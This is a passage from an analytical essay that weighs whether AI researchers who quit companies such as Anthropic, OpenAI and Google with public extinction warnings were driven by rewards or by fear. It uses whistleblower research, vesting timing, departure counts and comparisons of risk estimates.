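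### Verified awards and immediate attention

An American whistleblower who wants a False Claims Act award must do almost the opposite of what Coxon did. The suit begins in secret so that the government can investigate without alerting the company, and a judge can dismiss it if the whistleblower discusses it publicly. Most suits stay secret for about two years. The law also bars claims that repeat an earlier lawsuit or already public information. Coxon said he had only repeated in public what AI researchers discuss in private, and a statement like that would be unlikely to earn an award even if it concerned fraud.

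The table compares these awards with the other benefits a person might expect from speaking.

| Benefit | When it arrives | Does it depend on being right? |
|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act award | About four years after filing, on average | Usually, through a settlement or judgment |
| Unemployment benefits | Soon after losing a job | No |
| Press attention | Within hours or days | No |
| Standing among AI safety advocates | Within days, but can change over years | Only loosely |
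| Nonprofit job or grant | Within weeks or months | Mostly on skill and past work |

If a False Claims Act case could pay a whistleblower $760,000, someone who sees a 50 percent chance of success expects $380,000. Someone who sees a 5 percent chance expects $38,000 and may still lose a job. A newspaper interview is worth the same to both because it does not depend on winning a case. The evidence that cash awards do little harm to accuracy therefore cannot show that attention is equally harmless.

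Unemployment benefits are a better comparison for a nonprofit job that pays less than an AI company. People can receive either one even if their warning is wrong, and both reduce a financial loss without turning it into a profit. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos's results suggest that this kind of help can lead people with real information to come forward. The comparison is imperfect because workers who resign often cannot claim unemployment benefits. The benefits encouraged people to complain despite the risk of being fired, whereas a job offer from the critic network encourages them to leave.

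The best available evidence on attention as a reward concerns journalists. Dyck and colleagues compared 17 journalists who had exposed a fraud with 154 others in similar positions. Within three years, 6 percent of the first group had moved to a lesser job, versus 26 percent of the others. Employees who exposed fraud had no comparable career benefit. Journalists exposed 13 percent of the frauds, but their share rose to 24 percent when the economists gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements.

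The hope of recognition may therefore draw people toward the biggest stories. In AI, it could encourage someone to warn of extinction risk from a famous company when they might otherwise have described a narrower problem at an obscure one. That would distort which warnings the public hears without making any one warning false. But the sample contains only journalists whose stories held up, so it cannot show how many others sought fame with false stories.

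Publicity can also encourage people to speak for reasons other than fame. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, noted that employees often do not know about reporting programmes or doubt that officials will act. They called the effect of press releases on whistleblowing an open question. News of Coxon's reception might similarly persuade even a worried researcher who dislikes attention that someone will listen.

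### Claims that no inspector can check

All these studies concern claims about things that have already happened, such as a false bill or an unsafe machine. Officials can check these claims by demanding records, questioning witnesses or visiting the site. The possibility of a check probably makes claims more accurate even before anyone investigates, because people who know their claims are false have reason to keep quiet.

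Some statements by people who left AI companies are of this kind, such as Jan Leike's complaint about computing power at OpenAI. If a departing employee accused a company of skipping a promised safety test, the whistleblower studies would be a reasonable guide. They would suggest investigating the accusation even if the employee had a new job waiting, and would give little reason to presume it false because of that job.

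Coxon's main warning is a forecast, and this research does not show whether rewards make forecasts less accurate. A forecaster can exaggerate without inventing any facts, or even noticing it. The studies therefore cannot rule out the suspicion that attention has inflated a prediction about extinction, but they do not support it either, since none of them found that people became less truthful when they had less to lose by speaking.

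## Whether the pattern of departures fits the reward explanation

Outsiders can't see why a particular researcher resigned, but they can look for patterns across many departures. If people left publicly because they expected rewards, they would probably wait for their shares to vest, and most would probably come from the circles that offer the rewards. More of them would leave as the rewards grew, few would leave quietly, and their warnings would be more extreme than what their colleagues say in private.

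A pattern supports the reward explanation only if it would be less likely among people who left because they feared AI. Several of these patterns would be just as likely among those people.

### Waiting for shares to vest

Someone who left to make money would try not to give any up. They would have the clearest reason to stay just before a vesting cliff, when waiting a few weeks can be worth a great deal. After the cliff, shares usually vest gradually. A $2 million grant spread over four years vests at about $42,000 a month, so a researcher always loses something by leaving and has no obvious date to wait for until the grant runs out.

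The table shows how long some of the leavers worked at their companies. Kokotajlo's dates come from Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), and Adler's come from Nolan. The figure for Leike is a minimum, because it is based on a farewell message, quoted by Fortune (2024), from a colleague who had worked with him for two and a half years.

| Leaver | Company | Time there | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Anthropic | 4 months | Left two months before the cliff |
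| Kokotajlo | OpenAI | About 2 years | Vested, but he put them at risk |
| Leike | OpenAI | At least 2.5 years | Vesting dates not public |
| Adler | OpenAI | 4 years | Vesting dates not public |
| O'Callahan | Google | Unconfirmed | Vesting dates not public |

Coxon's timing contradicts the prediction. He gave up unvested shares over worries about AI, and so did an Nvidia engineer named Pantaleoni. The Information reported that Pantaleoni gave up a substantial amount because he disliked how a few large companies dominated AI. He published a book on the subject soon afterwards, so he may have gained some attention in return.

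Adler left after four years, a common vesting period for share grants, so he may have been waiting for the last of his shares. Or he may have gradually lost confidence in the company over that time. Without his vesting dates, we can't tell which explanation is right, and the same is true for Leike.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 will provide another, imperfect test. If many employees resign with warnings as soon as they can sell their shares, sceptics will say they waited for the money. But a frightened employee with a family might also wait until they could afford to leave.

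### Ties to the critic network

If support from the critic network drove the exits, most leavers should come from its own circles.

Many of the departures fit the reward explanation. Leike, Adler, Sharma and Benton all worked on safety, as did Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, who left Google DeepMind in 2026. Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* reported that Engels had joined METR and that Chughtai's next job would be to help more people work on reducing catastrophic AI risk. Both therefore stayed within the AI safety community. Engels had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, which could have given him shares.

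Fear would also produce a similar pattern, with many safety researchers among the leavers, because people who worry about AI are more likely to choose safety work. As an invented example, suppose a tenth of a company's researchers work on safety, and 20 percent of them are badly worried, compared with 2 percent of everyone else. If worried people in both groups are equally likely to leave, safety staff will account for just over half of the resulting exits, even when nobody is rewarded. A large share of safety researchers among the leavers is therefore weak evidence for the reward explanation.

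Anthropic's record fits the prediction poorly. The company has close ties to the AI safety community, so its employees should have been among the first to use the network's support. But RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, citing the Wall Street Journal, described Coxon as one of the first to leave Anthropic over AI risk, while several people had already left OpenAI and other companies. Anthropic's employees may have trusted their employer more, or had more valuable shares to lose.

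Coxon is hard to classify. He had rationalist friends but was not prominent among safety advocates, and Hindustan Times reported that his friends had not thought him especially likely to quit an AI job for ethical reasons.

Robert O'Callahan is a clearer exception. He resigned from Google on 25 September 2026, 17 days after Coxon left Anthropic. He worked on chip design tools in a team developing a new generation of chips to make AI faster and cheaper. In a post quoted by thezvi, he wrote that AI was "already progressing too fast, so I had to quit".

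O'Callahan explained his resignation to colleagues by saying that a follower of Jesus should not ignore the effects of his work, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌员工因担忧超级智能辞职* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report. He also said that he could not realistically move to a Google project that would not speed up AI. Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'* reported that he had no firm plans for a new job and intended to keep maintaining his own debugging tools.

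He had chosen his leaving date some time earlier because of a backpacking trip with friends, and he said it had "nothing to do with" the other resignations. Sceptics can doubt this, since he had just seen how widely a resignation post could spread. But when Business Insider asked him for comment, he referred the reporter to his blog, which someone hoping for fame would be unlikely to do.

Another Google DeepMind researcher, Alex Turner (turntrout), had left over a different issue. He said in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he resigned because Google sold AI to the military without restrictions against killer robots or mass spying. He had tried for months to prevent this while "powerful ethicists and institutions" stayed silent. Their silence would have given him little reason to expect people outside the company to reward him for leaving.

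The large number of safety researchers among those who left therefore fits both explanations, but O'Callahan's case counts against the idea that people leave because of the critic network's support.

### Departures before and after September 2026

Coxon's resignation showed other researchers how much attention a warning could attract. If attention motivates people to leave, public departures should have become more common afterwards, relative to the number of people working at AI companies.

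Journalists have counted earlier exits differently. Lichtenberg called Coxon's exit at least the fifth notable safety-motivated departure or mass statement since 2023, counting the July 2026 employee letter. *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»* (Nikitas, 2026) listed Coxon and nine other scientists who had resigned and warned about AI. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* included Ilya Sutskever, although he left OpenAI without public criticism.

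By a rough count, nine people left publicly between May 2023 and August 2026, or one every four to five months. They are Hinton, Kokotajlo, Leike, Adler, Sharma, Hitzig, Turner, and two others from OpenAI, Caitlin Kalinowski and the safety researcher William Saunders. The count surely misses people whose warnings received little coverage. In September 2026 alone, four or five people announced or explained such a departure, but most of them had left before Coxon did.

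| Researcher | Left | Spoke publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Chughtai | Summer 2026 | August or September (reports differ) |
| Engels | About three weeks before he spoke | September, after Coxon |
| Benton | Late August | 11 September |
| Coxon | 8 September | 8 September |
| O'Callahan | 25 September | 25 September |

Chughtai, Engels and Benton left before the response to Coxon, so it could not have caused their departures. Only O'Callahan left after it, and he says he had already chosen the date. The response may have encouraged people to explain their departures publicly, as Benton said it encouraged him to do, but there is little sign that it had caused anyone to resign by the end of September.

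The burst of statements may have come from researchers who wanted some of the attention Coxon was getting, or from researchers who saw that the public was finally listening and thought a warning would do more good than before. The news had also become more alarming. Chughtai cited the Hugging Face attack, which happened in July and would have worried researchers whether or not anyone rewarded them for saying so.

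Any longer comparison also has to account for the companies' growth. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and about 1,700 a year later, so the number of public exits could have doubled without any individual becoming more likely to leave. Dividing public exits by the number of researchers at each company would give a better comparison, but the companies don't regularly publish how many researchers they have.

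The July letter, which more than 1,300 employees signed, gives a rough idea of how rare public exits still are. Even if all five people in the table had signed it, fewer than 0.4 percent of the signatories would have left publicly by the end of September. Many signatories may have been only mildly worried, but if leaving had become an attractive career move for worried researchers, few had made that move.

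Dismissals make later counts of departures harder to interpret. In *AI #190*, thezvi wrote that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers in October without a good explanation. The researchers did not choose to leave, so counting them as public exits would overstate the influence of rewards.

The record after September 2026 is too short to show whether larger rewards lead to more resignations. People need time to find another job and prepare their families, so an effect might not appear until 2027.

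### How many people leave quietly

If safety researchers who left usually benefited from warning the public, we would expect most of them to do it. The best evidence on whether they do comes from OpenAI in 2024. Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety there and about 16 remained, so about 14 had left. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" and said those who left had not coordinated.

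Goldman named ten people who had left, including Leike and two OpenAI co-founders, Sutskever and John Schulman. Leike was the only one she quoted criticising the company. The other nine may have made criticisms she did not report, but on this evidence they left quietly.

Kokotajlo and Saunders also left in 2024 and criticised OpenAI. Adding them brings the total to three critics out of 12, so 75 percent left quietly. Todor Markov, who was on Goldman's list, attacked Altman publicly in 2025. If we count him as well, the share who stayed silent falls to two-thirds. We can therefore estimate that between two-thirds and nine-tenths of these researchers left without a public warning.

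This contradicts the idea that speaking out usually brings rewards. Most of these people had worked on a subject that journalists cared about, at the world's most famous AI company, and they gave up the chance of attention. However, some may have stayed cautious even after OpenAI withdrew its threat to critics' shares in May 2024, and others may have had no complaint. A sceptic can still argue that rewards persuade the few people who particularly enjoy attention.

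Companies also reorganise their safety teams, and people may leave because their jobs have changed. Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which prepared for the arrival of very powerful AI. Fortune (2024) reported that when he left in October 2024, OpenAI was disbanding the team and moving its members elsewhere. Kokotajlo suspected that most people who left that year shared his fear that OpenAI was not ready for AGI, but admitted he could not speak for all of them.

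Researchers also leave for ordinary professional reasons. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* reported that many DeepMind researchers were frustrated by limited access to Google's AI chips while Google sold them to competitors such as Anthropic. Someone who leaves over this has little reason to publish a warning about extinction. To measure how often worried people speak out, we would need to know how many of those who left quietly were worried.

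Nobody has published a similar count of people who left quietly in the autumn of 2026, when the potential rewards were larger. If most departing safety researchers now speak publicly, the reward explanation will look stronger than it did in 2024.

### Why famous leavers are a misleading sample

People who argue that leaving pays usually point to well-known cases, but those cases are well known partly because the leavers received so much attention. An example with invented figures shows how this can mislead. Suppose 40 people leave AI companies, five of them speak publicly, and two of those five become famous. Speaking costs each of the five $150,000 because some employers no longer want to hire them. The famous two each earn $300,000 from books and lectures, while the other three earn nothing extra.

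The five people who spoke out gained $600,000 in total but lost $750,000, so on average each was $30,000 worse off. An observer who knows only about the famous two will conclude that speaking out earns a profit of $150,000. Someone deciding whether to speak out cannot know whether they will become famous, so the average for all five is a better guide to the expected reward.

The 35 people who left quietly do not belong in that average, because they never took the risk of speaking out. They do count in estimating how many people the prospect of a reward persuaded to speak. Even if all five who spoke did so only for the rewards, that prospect did not persuade the other 35, who were seven-eighths of those who left.

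Real cases suggest that leaving rarely brings fame. Nathan Lambert writes in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) that people had been warning about AI for years, but most of their warnings went unnoticed outside their own community. Saunders, for example, compared OpenAI to the Titanic and said that many people there thought they could be three years from something dangerous. His warning was about as dramatic as Coxon's but had far less effect.

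A sceptic could reply that researchers, like other observers, overestimate the rewards of a public exit. This is possible, but showing it would require evidence of what a particular leaver expected.

### Whether leavers exaggerate

The last prediction is that people who leave publicly will give more extreme warnings than their former colleagues give in private. The best available comparison is a set of interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do and what motivates them. In September 2026 it published videos of 12 current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

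The table compares some of their estimates with others from inside and outside the companies. Nanda's estimate is from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, and Irving's and the survey results are from SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. About seven months after he left OpenAI, Kokotajlo gave his figure to Borel and Rothschild (2024) in *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?*.

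| Person or group | Position | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI publicly | About 20% that AI kills everyone |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% for human extinction |
| Neel Nanda | At Google DeepMind | At least 10% for human extinction |
| Evan Hubinger | At Anthropic | Over 10% that AI kills everyone within a decade |
| Paul Christiano | On the OpenAI Foundation's board | About 50% for an AI takeover if companies build as fast as they can |
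| AI Impacts survey | 1,489 respondents | Median 10%, mean 18% for extinction or permanent severe disempowerment |

These people were answering different questions, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, while Christiano's assumes that nobody slows development. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano says he expects a lower risk if governments and companies respond sensibly. Kokotajlo also gave a 70 percent chance of some sort of catastrophe, which could include events that most people would survive.

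Still, Kokotajlo, who left most publicly, did not give the highest estimate of extinction. His 20 percent is close to the survey's average, though twice its median. He later said in his Palisade interview that superintelligence would probably be under nobody's control and that this was as dangerous as it sounded. But he gave no new probability, so we can't tell whether he had become more pessimistic or was describing the same fear more vividly.

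Coxon and Hubinger both said that current models posed little risk and that they were worried about superintelligence. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) included Hubinger's clarification, which he posted while still working at Anthropic.

The interviews are weaker evidence about what the average employee believes. Palisade said that it found interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety staff were overrepresented. It had published only 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded. Palisade broadly agrees with Coxon, so it had some reason to prefer interviews that supported him. The survey reached a wider group, but only about a tenth of those contacted replied.

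Coxon said in his resignation thread, quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, a former employee who accurately repeats what colleagues say in private will sound more extreme than those colleagues do in public. Palisade's interviewees were mostly former employees, which thezvi attributed to pressure on current employees to keep quiet, adding that Anthropic's staff sometimes lack permission to speak. The only interviewee from Anthropic, Jeffrey Ladish, had already left.

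People who stay also have reasons to slant what they say. Mary Phuong, who works at Google DeepMind, told viewers to distrust her because the company pays her, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*. Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks. He may be right about his work, but anyone who wants to keep such a job has a reason to believe that it reduces the risks.

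If other leavers had learned to exaggerate from seeing Coxon's huge audience, their warnings should have become more extreme after his. Engels spoke of a real but hard-to-quantify chance that AI could cause serious harm within five years. O'Callahan wrote that he did not think disaster was certain, but that the uncertainty was itself alarming. Both were more cautious than Coxon, but Chughtai's warning that AI could "kill us all" was similar to his. Three people are too few to show a trend, and an anonymous survey of current and former employees would be a much better test.
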